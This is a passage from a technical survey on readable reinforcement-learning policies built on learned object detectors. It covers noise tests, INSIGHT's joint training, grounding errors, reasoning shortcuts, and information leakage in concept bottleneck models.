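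The near-tie in Pong comes from the best of four settings. The rules with learned objects scored 14.4 in that setting and −7.6, −3.2 and −3.8 in the other three, against −20.7 for random play. A rule set can therefore play Pong well from pixels, and better than the human score of 9.3 that the study quotes, but these results don't show that it does so dependably.

The detection scores did not predict these results. Boxing had the best extractor of the three games, but its policy lost the most points. Pong's extractor often missed the ball, yet its policy's performance hardly dropped. Grandien and colleagues had expected both to be good enough after measuring the extractors alone. One reason for the mismatch may be that this measurement left out the tracker. Another may be that different errors matter in the two games. A Pong policy can miss the ball in a few frames and still move the paddle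 in time, whereas a Boxing policy has to judge a short distance to an opponent whose outline changes with every punch.

### The noise test and systematic errors

Before DINSA, Delfosse and colleagues ran a simpler test of how SCoBots handle imperfect object detection. They took the simulator's object lists, dropped detections with 5% probability, and added random position errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. They based these noise levels on the measured performance of an earlier unsupervised extractor. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as without it in every game except Kangaroo. The test used only the neural versions of the agents, so it did not show whether a decision tree would be equally robust.

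Performance on Kangaroo may have suffered because the game has many objects on the screen. If the detector independently has a 5% chance of missing each object, it misses at least one in 14% of frames with three objects and in 40% of frames with ten.

The noise is mild for a game like Pong. If the ball and paddle positions each have an error of 3 pixels, the distance between them has an error of about 4.2 pixels (3 × √2). The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the error exceeds half its height in only about 6% of frames. Successive errors are also independent, so movements too far up or down tend to cancel out, and the average error over nine frames shrinks to 1.4 pixels. The chance of missing the ball three times in a row is about one in 5,000.

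Errors of a trained detector behave differently because they depend on the image. If a network misplaces the ball by 8 pixels whenever the ball is near the top wall, averaging over nine frames still leaves an error of 8 pixels. If it fails to recognise an unusual pose, it will miss the object for as long as the pose lasts. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, but a standard Kalman filter assumes that errors average out to zero. Their test also included no objects with the wrong name, the error that spoiled the extractor in Skiing.

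A comparison with DINSA supports this. The random noise did not noticeably harm performance in Boxing, but a neural agent lost 28 of its 93 points there when it used the learned extractor. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies differ in other ways, including the length of training.

Training the policy on the detector's own output can compensate for some systematic errors. If the detector always places the ball 5 pixels too high, reinforcement learning can shift a cutoff by 5 pixels with no loss of performance. Earlier experiments lost performance when they replaced ground-truth objects with learned ones only after training, and Delfosse and colleagues credit DINSA with improving on this by training with the learned extractor from the start. But the cutoff then contains a correction that the reader can't see. A rule that appears to aim below the ball is actually aiming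 at it, and the rule becomes wrong if someone installs a more accurate detector. The policy also can't correct an error that depends on something outside its features, such as the colour of the background.

### Object vectors without named properties

DINSA outputs names and coordinates because its designers added steps that produce them. Slot-based models omit those steps. Their front end represents a scene as a fixed number of vectors, called slots. At each image location, the model divides a total weight of one among the slots, so giving one slot more weight leaves less for the others. A decoder produces a separate image from each slot and combines these images into one frame. The model is trained to make that frame match the original image.

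*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) used such a front end for simulated robot arms and found that it greatly improved performance. On four tasks where the robot had to find the object that differed in colour from the rest, the system succeeded in 74.6% of attempts on average, compared with 33.1% for DreamerV3, a leading method that represents the whole scene at once. A version of the system with an ordinary image encoder succeeded in 6.9%.

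These slots would be poor inputs for a readable program because no entry stands for height or colour, which leaves the program nothing to compare with a cutoff. The order of the slots has no meaning either. Mosbach and colleagues also keep training the front end after its initial training. This lets the slots adapt to scenes that random play never produced, but it could change the meaning of any rule that uses their entries. They base their claim to interpretability on maps of what the policy attends to, which have the same limits as importance maps. A designer could train another network to extract positions from the slots, but that network would also need to be checked.

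### Pretrained vision models

Since 2023, designers have been able to use general-purpose vision models instead of training an extractor for each task. These models take a prompt, such as a word, a box or a click, and return the outline of the matching object. Object names then come from the prompt, so designers no longer need k-means or the simulator's labels.

*SegDAC* (2025), a system for reinforcement learning from images, combines two frozen models of this kind. The detector, YOLO-World, receives a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background", and proposes boxes. EfficientViT-SAM then outlines the object within each box. It receives only the box's coordinates, so a wrong label doesn't affect the outline, but a program that selects objects by name would still act on the wrong object. The number of outlines changes from frame to frame because the detector reports only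 the objects it detects, so a program reading them would need its own convention for missing objects, as DINSA did.

*Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such front ends can replace simulator state. Its method turns one demonstration of a task into an "effect program", a record of how the objects moved, where the demonstrator held them and where they ended up, which a robot arm then carries out. When the program came from camera images outlined by SAM 2, a model that follows objects through video, the robot placed a bowl on a stove in 26 of 30 attempts, compared with 27 of 30 when the program came from the simulator. On a task that places a bottle on a cabinet, the robot succeeded 19 times with the image version and 12 times with the simulator version.

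In those runs, the robot still took the objects' current positions from the simulator while it acted. When Hu and colleagues replaced these as well, so that nothing in the loop depended on simulator state, the robot succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts across both tasks, compared with 39 with full simulator access. Random errors of one centimetre also left the success rate unchanged. Hu and colleagues caution that repeated training runs can differ by as much as the gaps they discuss, so the bottle result is not evidence that images work better than simulator state.

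Unlike the other programs in this subject, an effect program is a set of coordinates that a person can edit, for instance to move the bowl's destination by 10 centimetres. A network with 71.5 million parameters determines how the arm should move. The study shows that a pretrained model can supply accurate positions for a few rigid objects on a table, but it doesn't test a readable rule. On the real arm, a person identified each object by clicking on it in the first frame.

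### Programs that call a detector

In an approach known as code as policy, a language model receives a task in words and writes code, usually in Python, that calls pretrained perception models and robot controls. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test suite for this approach, in which programs can call SAM 3 to outline an object from a description and Molmo 2 to point at one. The study ran 12 language models on seven robot tasks under several conditions. Average success was higher when programs received true object positions than when they relied on these vision models. This comparison separates planning errors from perception errors, as the ground-truth rows do for DINSA.

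The programs are readable, but according to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), they don't check what the detector returns, so perception is "trusted, not verified". The survey adds that the chance of failure compounds over the steps of a long task. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Without a check along the way, an error in the middle shows up only at the end.

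Several studies describe such errors. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), a detector meant to find a white ring returned the yellow one, and the robot pressed a rod into the table until its protective stop halted it. The program's code still described fetching the white ring. *PhysCaP* (2026) reports that a vague description can make the system measure the wrong object when several look alike, and that the mistaken measurement then affects later decisions. The programs in *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) keep a running record of each object's position, size and class, and a recognition error puts a wrong value into that record under a correct-looking name.

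*ENPIRE* (2026) found that the wording of the prompt also affects detection. With the original task wording, SAM 3 found the right object in 10 of 20 cases at low image resolution and 14 of 20 at higher resolution. Prompts rewritten by a coding agent raised these figures to 14 and 17. But the rewriting changes what the words in the program mean to a reader, because the agent chose them for how the detector responds, and they may no longer be the words a person would use for the object.

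Language models can also make part of the front end readable. In *OpenRUA* (2026), agents wrote their own programs to compute positions from a depth camera, and over 90% of the robot's movement targets could be traced to coordinates these programs computed. A reader can follow these calculations from depth reading to target. However, the agent must first recognise the parts in the image, which happens inside a neural network.

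A program may be able to read simple images without a neural network. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that play video games from screenshots, and revise them after watching recordings of up to eight one-minute attempts. One program for the puzzle game 2048 reads the board from patches of the image. Across 170 tasks, the programs made 47.8% of the possible progress on average, compared with 30.9% for a small neural network trained to play directly. Some programs can also call fixed vision models, so not all of them are fully readable. Even readable perception code doesn't make a failure easy to diagnose. Qiu and colleagues point out that when the snake crashes in Snake, the program may have misjudged the position of its head, followed an unsafe rule or turned too late.

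Planning and execution can cause more failures than perception. *RoboARC* (2026), which tests coding agents on physical puzzles, attributes 5% of failed attempts to perception, 25% to poor planning and 38% to faulty execution among agents that had to perceive the scene themselves. These agents located parts to within millimetres but misjudged how far the parts extended. The study counts a wrong target as a planning error, so some mistakes that began in perception may appear under planning.

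## Perception adjusted by the reward signal

If an object detector stays fixed while a program learns to use it, the program's score has no influence on the detector. The detector may locate a decorative object perfectly and keep missing the ball. Some designers therefore keep training the detector while the policy learns, so that rewards adjust both. This tends to raise scores, but a feature may stop representing what it is named for, because reward depends only on the actions, and features that mean something else can produce the same actions.

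### How INSIGHT trains perception and policy together

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a system, INSIGHT, in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* and tested it on nine Atari games. Its policy is a set of formulas over object coordinates, and a small neural network computes those coordinates from the screen.

The network learns to predict object coordinates from automatically generated labels. Luo and colleagues trained an ordinary neural agent for ten million steps and saved 10,000 consecutive frames from the last million. FastSAM, a pretrained model that outlines the objects in an image, marked the objects in the first frame and looked for new ones in every tenth frame. DeAOT, a pretrained tracker, followed each object through the sequence so that it kept the same number. Each frame's labels list the numbered objects present, their sizes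 and the coordinates of their centres, scaled from 0 to 1 along each axis.

The perception network converts four recent frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, into 2,048 hidden values. Separate branches then predict whether each object is present, its size and its coordinates. INSIGHT takes 2 milliseconds per step of Pong, compared with 50 for a policy built on SPACE, the autoencoder that DINSA also uses. According to Luo and colleagues, earlier work kept SPACE fixed while the policy learned because SPACE is slow.

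The program is an equation learner, a network whose units compute squares, cubes, products and sums. A penalty pushes most of its weights towards zero, and the rest can be written out as formulas that give each action a score. Luo and colleagues expected that short formulas over coordinates would explore a game poorly, so they added a neural actor that reads the 2,048 hidden numbers instead of the coordinates. The neural actor plays the game during training, and the formulas are distilled from it as it learns, by copying its action probabilities. After training, only the formulas are needed.

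The joint loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = L_ppo + L_ng + λ_reg · L_reg + λ_cnn · L_cnn

The reward enters training through L_ppo, the loss of Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This loss adjusts both the neural actor and the perception network. L_ng measures how far the formulas' action probabilities are from the neural actor's, and L_reg is the penalty on the formulas' weights. L_cnn compares the perception network's predictions with the labels from FastSAM and the tracker. Luo and colleagues set λ_reg to 0.001 and λ_cnn to 2.

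Of the four terms, only L_cnn ties the coordinates to their names. For each object present in a frame, one part of L_cnn adds |x − x̂| + |y − ŷ|, the distances between the labelled and predicted coordinates. The other three terms contain no information about where anything is on the screen. L_cnn ties an output only to a numbered object, so somebody still has to work out which number is the agent's paddle.

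The tie is also intermittent. Proximal Policy Optimization goes over each batch of experience several times, and the full loss is used only in the last pass. In earlier passes, only L_ppo adjusts the perception network. Luo and colleagues found that using L_cnn and L_ng in every pass hurt performance, possibly because these losses changed the network too abruptly.

### Scores and coordinate errors

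To measure what reward contributes, Luo and colleagues also trained a version with the perception network frozen before policy learning. The table lists INSIGHT's scores beside those of a neural policy of the same design trained without the labels, then the coordinate errors with and without refinement by reward. Errors are percentages of the coordinate range, and all figures are averages over three training runs.

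| Game | INSIGHT score | Neural score | Relevant objects, refined | Relevant objects, frozen | All objects, refined | All objects, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
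| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 14.8 | 18.7 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 6.5 |

INSIGHT had the higher average score in seven games. Some of the gaps probably reflect unstable neural runs. In Breakout, for example, the neural policy's scores averaged 260 with a standard deviation of 184. Still, a policy made of formulas scored about as well as a neural one, which earlier readable policies had done only in Pong. Refinement was important to this result, since the frozen version scored lower in all five games of the main comparison.

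Refinement lowered the error on relevant objects in eight games, though hardly at all in Qbert, and more than doubled it in Breakout. Over all objects, the error rose in seven games, stayed the same in BeamRider and fell only in Pong. Luo and colleagues note on their project page that accuracy rises for objects the policy needs and falls for the others.

The second half of that claim depends on which objects count as relevant. Luo and colleagues say they identified these objects through symbolic regression, which fits formulas to data, but not whether they used one list per game or a separate list for each version of the system. Two details suggest separate lists. One version has a neural policy, and therefore no formula, and the paper gives no relevant-object error for it, although a shared list would have made it possible to calculate one. Another version, whose formulas learn directly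 from reward without copying a neural actor, has nearly the same error on relevant objects as on all objects in every game, as it would if its formulas used almost all the objects.

If each version did define its own list of objects, the comparison is uneven. Suppose a detector misplaces one object by 2% and another by 20%. With that detector, a formula that uses both objects has an average error of 11%, and one that uses only the first has an error of 2%. So refinement might have lowered the error partly by leading the formulas to objects that were easy to locate. The errors over all objects don't have this problem, and they clearly fell only in Pong. Scoring every version on one fixed list of objects per game would show whether refinement improved the detector.

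Both kinds of error are also measured against labels that can be wrong. Luo and colleagues checked their labelling method against OCAtari in three games. The method found 98.7% of the objects OCAtari lists in Pong and 97.8% of those in Ms. Pac-Man, but only 30.5% of the objects it labelled in Ms. Pac-Man were on OCAtari's list.

In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, INSIGHT achieved a high score of 32.7 despite poor coordinates, and its three runs barely differed. The coordinate error averaged 14.8%, or about 24 pixels across the original screen or 31 pixels down it. Luo and colleagues don't investigate why the score was still high. The average covers several objects and both axes, so the error may lie mostly in positions that matter little for crossing. The coordinates may also be wrong in a consistent way that the formulas correct for, or the labels may be at fault. The game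 may even require very little perception.

A neural policy that received only the predicted coordinates scored 31.6 in Freeway after three million steps, and its error over all objects was 16.4% in the main comparison. The coordinates were therefore enough to play well, but this doesn't show that they meant what their names suggest. Replacing each coordinate in turn with a constant and measuring the change in score would show which ones the policy depends on.

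### The explanation of a Pong decision

The Pong policy consists of six formulas with roughly a hundred terms in total, too many for most readers to follow. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, explain the formulas in words. To have it explain a single decision, they gave it the value of every coordinate and the corresponding gradient, the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action changes with that coordinate.

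In the printed example, the agent moves its paddle up. The largest gradient for any coordinate of the ball is 0.0013, compared with 0.021 for the opponent's paddle, about 16 times as large, and 0.049 for the agent's own paddle. GPT-4 pointed out that the decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, which suggests that the agent exploits the opponent's fixed way of playing. The formulas are consistent with this, since none of their weights on the ball's coordinates exceeds about 0.15, while the largest weight on the agent's paddle is −8.2. This pattern could be found by reading the policy but not from its score of 20.9 out of 21.

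In the same example, however, the agent's paddle is listed at 1.0, the bottom edge of the screen, in three successive frames and at 0.0, the top edge, in the fourth. A paddle can't cross the whole screen in one step, so at least one of these readings is wrong. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-4 misjudged the paddle's motion, and they suspect that fluctuating predictions were the cause. The weight of −8.2 applies to the paddle's position in the latest frame, so a reading of 0.0 instead of 1.0 raises one of the scores for moving up by about 8. An average error of 1.4% can evidently include large errors at single moments, and an explanation that uses the named values repeats them.

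### Reward leaves the meaning of a feature open

A grounding error is the gap between the value supplied under a name and the quantity the name refers to. A short proof shows why reward cannot remove grounding errors in general.

A Pong program can move the paddle up if ball_y < paddle_y and down otherwise. Suppose a second front end supplies h(ball_y) and h(paddle_y) under the same two names, where h is any strictly increasing function. Because h preserves order, h(ball_y) < h(paddle_y) exactly when ball_y < paddle_y. The program therefore takes the same action in every frame and earns the same total reward with either front end, so the reward gives no basis for choosing the true positions during training.

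For example, suppose positions run from 0 to 160 and h(y) = y²/160. With the ball at 80 and the paddle at 120, the program receives 40 and 90 and correctly moves up. A person reading ball_y would think the ball is a quarter of the way down the screen when it is halfway down.

The argument extends to any transformation T of the features that never changes the program's output, meaning that P(T(z)) = P(z) for every list of feature values z. The front end T(g(x)) then leads to the same actions as g(x). Constants in the program rule out some of these transformations. If the Pong program also tested whether ball_y < 50, h would have to map positions below 50 to values below 50, and all other positions to values of 50 or more.

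But this protection disappears when the program and the front end learn together, because the constant can change too. A cutoff of 15.6 on the squared scale gives the same decisions as a cutoff of 50 on the true scale. In INSIGHT, the formulas would give the same action probabilities if a coordinate doubled and every weight that multiplies it were halved. The penalty L_reg would favour the doubled coordinate, since it allows smaller weights. Only L_cnn and a rule that clips coordinates to the range from 0 to 1 counteract such changes.

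The proof shows that reward permits grounding errors, but it does not show that training produces them. If a front end starts with accurate coordinates and distorting them would not raise the score, the reward signal does not push it to distort them. However, training usually changes a network's unrewarded outputs too, because they share weights with outputs that affect the score. INSIGHT's rising errors on irrelevant objects are consistent with this. The Breakout result is more worrying because the coordinates that the formulas use became less accurate.

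### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, have studied a closely related problem in classification called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gives correct outputs through a correct program but its learned concepts have the wrong meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. If the car learns only from images labelled "stop" or "go", it can classify pedestrians as red lights and still make every stop-or-go decision correctly. If designers then reuse the same concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians.

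Their formal account assumes that each image comes from a set of true concepts g, such as the presence of a pedestrian, plus stylistic details that don't affect the label. A neural network predicts concepts c from the image, and fixed rules β turn those concepts into a label. A reasoning shortcut is a concept predictor that fits the training labels as well as any predictor can but predicts concepts that differ from the true ones. More training of the same kind can't remove the shortcut, because the predictor already has the lowest possible loss.

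Marconato and colleagues also show how to count shortcuts. They assume that the image determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Let α be a map that sends each combination of true concepts to the combination the network predicts. The maps that fit the training data perfectly are those with

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

One of them is the intended map, which leaves every concept as it is. All the others are shortcuts.

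In one example, the label says whether the number of ones among three bits is odd. Four of the eight combinations of bits give each label. The network can map each combination to any of the four that share its label, so 4⁸ = 65,536 maps fit the data perfectly, even if the data include all eight combinations. Of these maps, 65,535 are shortcuts. If the network has to predict each bit from that bit alone, only four maps remain: the intended one and three that flip two of the bits. If the same function has to handle all three bits, only the intended map remains, because flipping all three changes the label.

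Experimental results match this calculation. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on the three-bit task until they had 30 models of each kind with near-optimal fit. All of these models learned a shortcut, but none did when the architecture was changed to keep the concepts separate.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, and gives an addition task in which a model can swap two digits without violating any constraint. The comparison between ball and paddle in the Pong example has a similar symmetry, because stretching both coordinates together doesn't change the result. The parallel is limited because studies of these shortcuts train models on correct labels, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to discover good actions by itself.

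### When the program is learned too

Most of this theory assumes that the rules are given and correct. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider models that learn the rules together with the concepts, as INSIGHT does with its formulas. This allows many more shortcuts. For the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 is odd, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

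In one experiment, the training data contained pairs of two odd digits, pairs of two even digits, and pairs with an odd digit before an even one. A model could fit them by reducing each digit to odd or even and taking the difference. This rule is simpler than the true one, but it fails when the even digit comes first. A model trained without any information about the concepts reached an F1 score of 0.99 on pairs like those in training, but only 0.01 on pairs with an even digit before an odd one. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Labels for every concept raised the second score only to 0.40. Adding direct training on the true rule raised it to 0.97.

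Bortolotti and colleagues find that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended concepts and rules. This holds under the two earlier assumptions and a third, that the rule layer never gains by spreading probability over several concept values. A designer could in principle check a task for shortcuts before training, but only if it has few enough concepts for the shortcuts to be counted.

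The 2025 definition of "intended" allows the learned concepts to be a reordering of the true ones, with any invertible change to each concept's values, as long as the rules undo the change. Both this definition and the stricter one from 2023 cover only concepts with finitely many values. If they were extended to coordinates, they would disagree about Pong. The squared positions would have the intended meaning under the 2025 definition, because the comparison gives the right answer on either scale, but they would be a shortcut under the 2023 definition, because they aren't the true positions. The looser definition is reasonable for predicting how a system will behave, but a person who looks at ball_y = 40 and wants to know where the ball is needs the stricter one.

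### Remedies

Training the same concepts on several tasks is one of the most effective remedies. Marconato and colleagues prove that it has the same effect as imposing all the tasks' rules at once. Models trained only on adding a few pairs of handwritten digits learned useless concepts, with F1 scores of almost zero, while models trained on both adding and multiplying the same digits scored at least 98%. For Pong, a second task that depends on whether the ball is more than 10 pixels above the paddle would rule out the squared positions, but not a front end that adds 5 pixels to the positions of both the ball and the paddle.

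Training on concept labels also improves concept predictions, though it can make action predictions less accurate. On real driving scenes described by 21 concepts, a model given traffic rules but no concept labels had F1 scores of 71.4% for actions and 39.4% for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. Choosing the weight for L_cnn in INSIGHT involves the same trade-off.

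Another remedy requires the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which should stop it from merging different things under one concept. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limitations of both reconstruction and concept labels. When Marconato and colleagues tested a restricted set of digit pairs, reconstruction alone left the concept scores near zero for all three kinds of model. Adding some concept labels and a term that encourages the model to use all concept values raised the scores to between 96% and 99% for two kinds, but only to 47% for the third. Bortolotti and colleagues found that such additions did not improve the quality of the concepts or the rules when the model had to learn both.

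In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) conclude that finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling remains an open problem. INSIGHT is a partial answer, because its labels come from pretrained models and require no human effort. It works only as well as those models do, and they performed very well in Pong and poorly in Ms. Pac-Man.

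### Whether to train perception on reward

The main argument for joint training is that refinement raised scores in all five games of INSIGHT's main comparison. It adds little computation, with policy learning taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 6.2 in Luo and colleagues' timings. They also show frames in which refinement fixed visible mistakes, such as a misplaced ball and missed enemies at the edge of the screen. In those frames, the refinement that raised scores also made the named variables more accurate.

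When a program's detector is frozen, the program's cutoffs can contain hidden corrections for the detector's errors. Joint training may remove these corrections, because a detector that is still learning can correct its own errors and the cutoffs can keep their natural meaning. But the reward does not require this outcome, and L_cnn encourages it only where the labels are right.

Measurements a designer made of the detector before policy learning may no longer hold afterwards. In Breakout, the error on relevant objects was 5.4% at the end of policy learning, up from an estimated 2.5% at the start, judging by the frozen version. A designer who had approved the detector and then read the finished formulas would have trusted coordinates with about twice the error of those they had checked. The score would not have revealed the problem, because INSIGHT still scored 410, well above the neural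 policy.

Joint training also makes the parts harder to reuse. A separately trained detector can work in a different program, but concepts learned to suit one program may fail in another, as in the ambulance example. This hardly matters for a game that nobody will change, but it matters much more for a car whose driving rules differ between countries.

Joint training is easier to defend when the loss has a separate term for the names and the designer measures the errors for each object again after training. Luo and colleagues found that INSIGHT's scores changed little when they varied the weight of L_cnn, which suggests that a designer could enforce the names more strictly with little loss in performance. They tested only the effect on scores, so it is unknown how much a heavier weight would improve accuracy. None of the versions they name drops L_cnn while keeping the formulas, so it is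 also unknown how far the coordinates drift when reward alone shapes them.

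## Concept bottlenecks, leakage and neural side channels

INSIGHT's loss combines a term for the reward with a term that ties each coordinate to its name. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) studied the same combination in image classification, where every training image comes with a correct answer. Later experiments on such models examined what a named value contains besides the thing it names, and the same problem arises when a program reads a network's outputs.

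### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts c from an input x, then predicts a label y from those concepts alone:

x → c → y, or ŷ = f(g(x))

The concept predictor g corresponds to the front end of a programmatic policy, and f corresponds to the program. In one of Koh and colleagues' two tasks, x is a knee X-ray, the concepts are ten graded findings such as bone spurs, and y is the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. In the other, x is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour, and y is one of 200 species. People label the concepts in the training images, and after training the model predicts them.

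In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts, so f meets g's mistakes only when the finished model runs. In sequential training, g learns in the same way and then stays fixed while f learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

L_task + λ · L_concept

where λ sets how much accurate concepts matter. Systems described earlier follow the same patterns. A program trained on the simulator's object list and then connected to a detector has had independent training, DINSA's training is sequential, and INSIGHT's is joint.

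| Training | X-ray grading error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The X-ray figures are root mean square errors, so lower is better. The bottleneck worsened performance on birds but not on X-rays. On birds, joint training recovered most of the loss and predicted the concepts slightly more accurately than the other two methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) similarly states that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but does not prepare f for noisy predictions, and that sequential training is a compromise.

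Koh and colleagues' main argument for these models is that people can intervene on them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can change just the bone spur value and let f compute a new grade. This only makes sense if that value represents the bone spur and nothing else.

### How a concept can carry a second message

Leakage is information that a concept value carries beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a Pong front end gives the program a single value, the probability that the ball is above the paddle. A reader will treat 0.71 and 0.74 as the same answer, since both round to "yes". But a front end trained jointly with the program could output 0.71 when the opponent's paddle is in the upper half of the screen and 0.74 when it is in the lower half. A program that compares the value with 0.725 would then act on the position of the opponent's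 paddle, although its only input is named for something else.

The concept loss hardly discourages leakage. When the correct label is "yes", the usual loss is −ln p, which is 0.34 for a probability of 0.71 and 0.30 for 0.74, and concept accuracy counts both as correct. A probability written to two decimals can take 50 values from 0.51 to 1.00 that all round to "yes", so it can carry up to 5.6 bits of extra information. A reader might suspect a cutoff at 0.725, but if the program multiplies the probability by a large weight and adds it to other terms, no such cutoff appears in the program's text.

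Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this by training models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of that concept. With the tenth concept, the oracle's error was 0.80, the independent model's 0.79 and the sequential model's 0.75, but the joint model's was 0.44. Whichever concept was used, the joint model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model trained with all ten. The joint model's value for a single concept must therefore carry much more information about the grade than the concept itself does.

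With all ten concepts, the oracle's error fell to 0.16, while the three trained models stayed between 0.42 and 0.44. The true findings largely determine the grade, so most of the independent model's error came from reading the X-ray.

Leakage is most useful to a model when its concepts are incomplete. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this. Training can then encode information about the spread in the value for tumour grade, and a clinician who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too. Programs for games also have incomplete inputs. OCAtari's object list leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man,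 so a front end trained on reward could increase its reward by encoding information about the walls in the coordinates it does supply.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage raises scores or leaves them unchanged, so a designer who looks only at accuracy won't notice it. The usual measures of leakage use information theory, where the mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B.

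Parisini and colleagues define two scores. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information one predicted concept carries about another. In their demonstration, a model learns two yes-or-no concepts and the label y = c₁ OR c₂. If the four combinations of concepts are equally common, the label has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and the true value of c₁ carries 0.31 bits about it. A predicted c₁ that fully determines the label therefore leaks 0.50 bits. When they set λ to 0.01, the predictions for c₁ resembled the label more than the concept.

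The two scores look only for information about labels and other concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a stricter criterion that counts any extra information about the input. If Z is the value the model supplies for a concept C, then Z leaks nothing when

I(Z; X | C) = 0

which means that anyone who already knows the true concept learns nothing more about the image X from Z. In the Pong example, suppose the opponent's paddle is in each half of the screen half of the time, independently of the ball, and the front end uses 0.26 and 0.29 for the same purpose when the answer is "no". Then I(Z; X | C) is 1 bit, and it falls to zero if the front end rounds its output.

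This criterion also counts genuine uncertainty as leakage. A front end that outputs 0.71 when the ball is blurred and 0.99 when it is sharp gives the program information about the blur. A designer might want that, for example to make a car slow down when pedestrian detection is uncertain. The program would then need a separate input named "confidence" so that a reader could see it being used.

Leakage measures can disagree sharply. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed Parisini and colleagues' scores for four kinds of model, with one training run each. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic one and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model scored near zero because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues looked for other facts about the image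 in the models' internal values. They found that the energy-based model kept about as many of these facts as an ordinary bottleneck on four of their five datasets and far more on the fifth. We can therefore conclude little from a low leakage score until someone has checked that the system's decision goes through the concepts.

Estimating these quantities is another source of error, because measuring how much information a value contains requires training a classifier. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the choice of classifier, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes comparing how well a classifier predicts the label from the predicted concepts and from the true ones. It starts with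 the concepts least related to the label, because if the predicted version of such a concept helps predict the label, it must contain other information. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model that classifies people as male or female stores the name of a basketball team under the concept "young".

### Adding a real bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual training imposes no bottleneck. The concept loss requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing limits what else the value contains. In the extreme case, a value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

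The Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds a training penalty to limit leakage. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the internal value towards 3 when the answer is "yes" and towards −3 when it is "no", whatever else the image contains. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On the model's internal scale, probabilities of 0.71 and 0.74 correspond to 0.90 and 1.05, a gap of 0.15. With that much noise, the best possible guess about which of the two the front end produced would be right only about 53% of the time.

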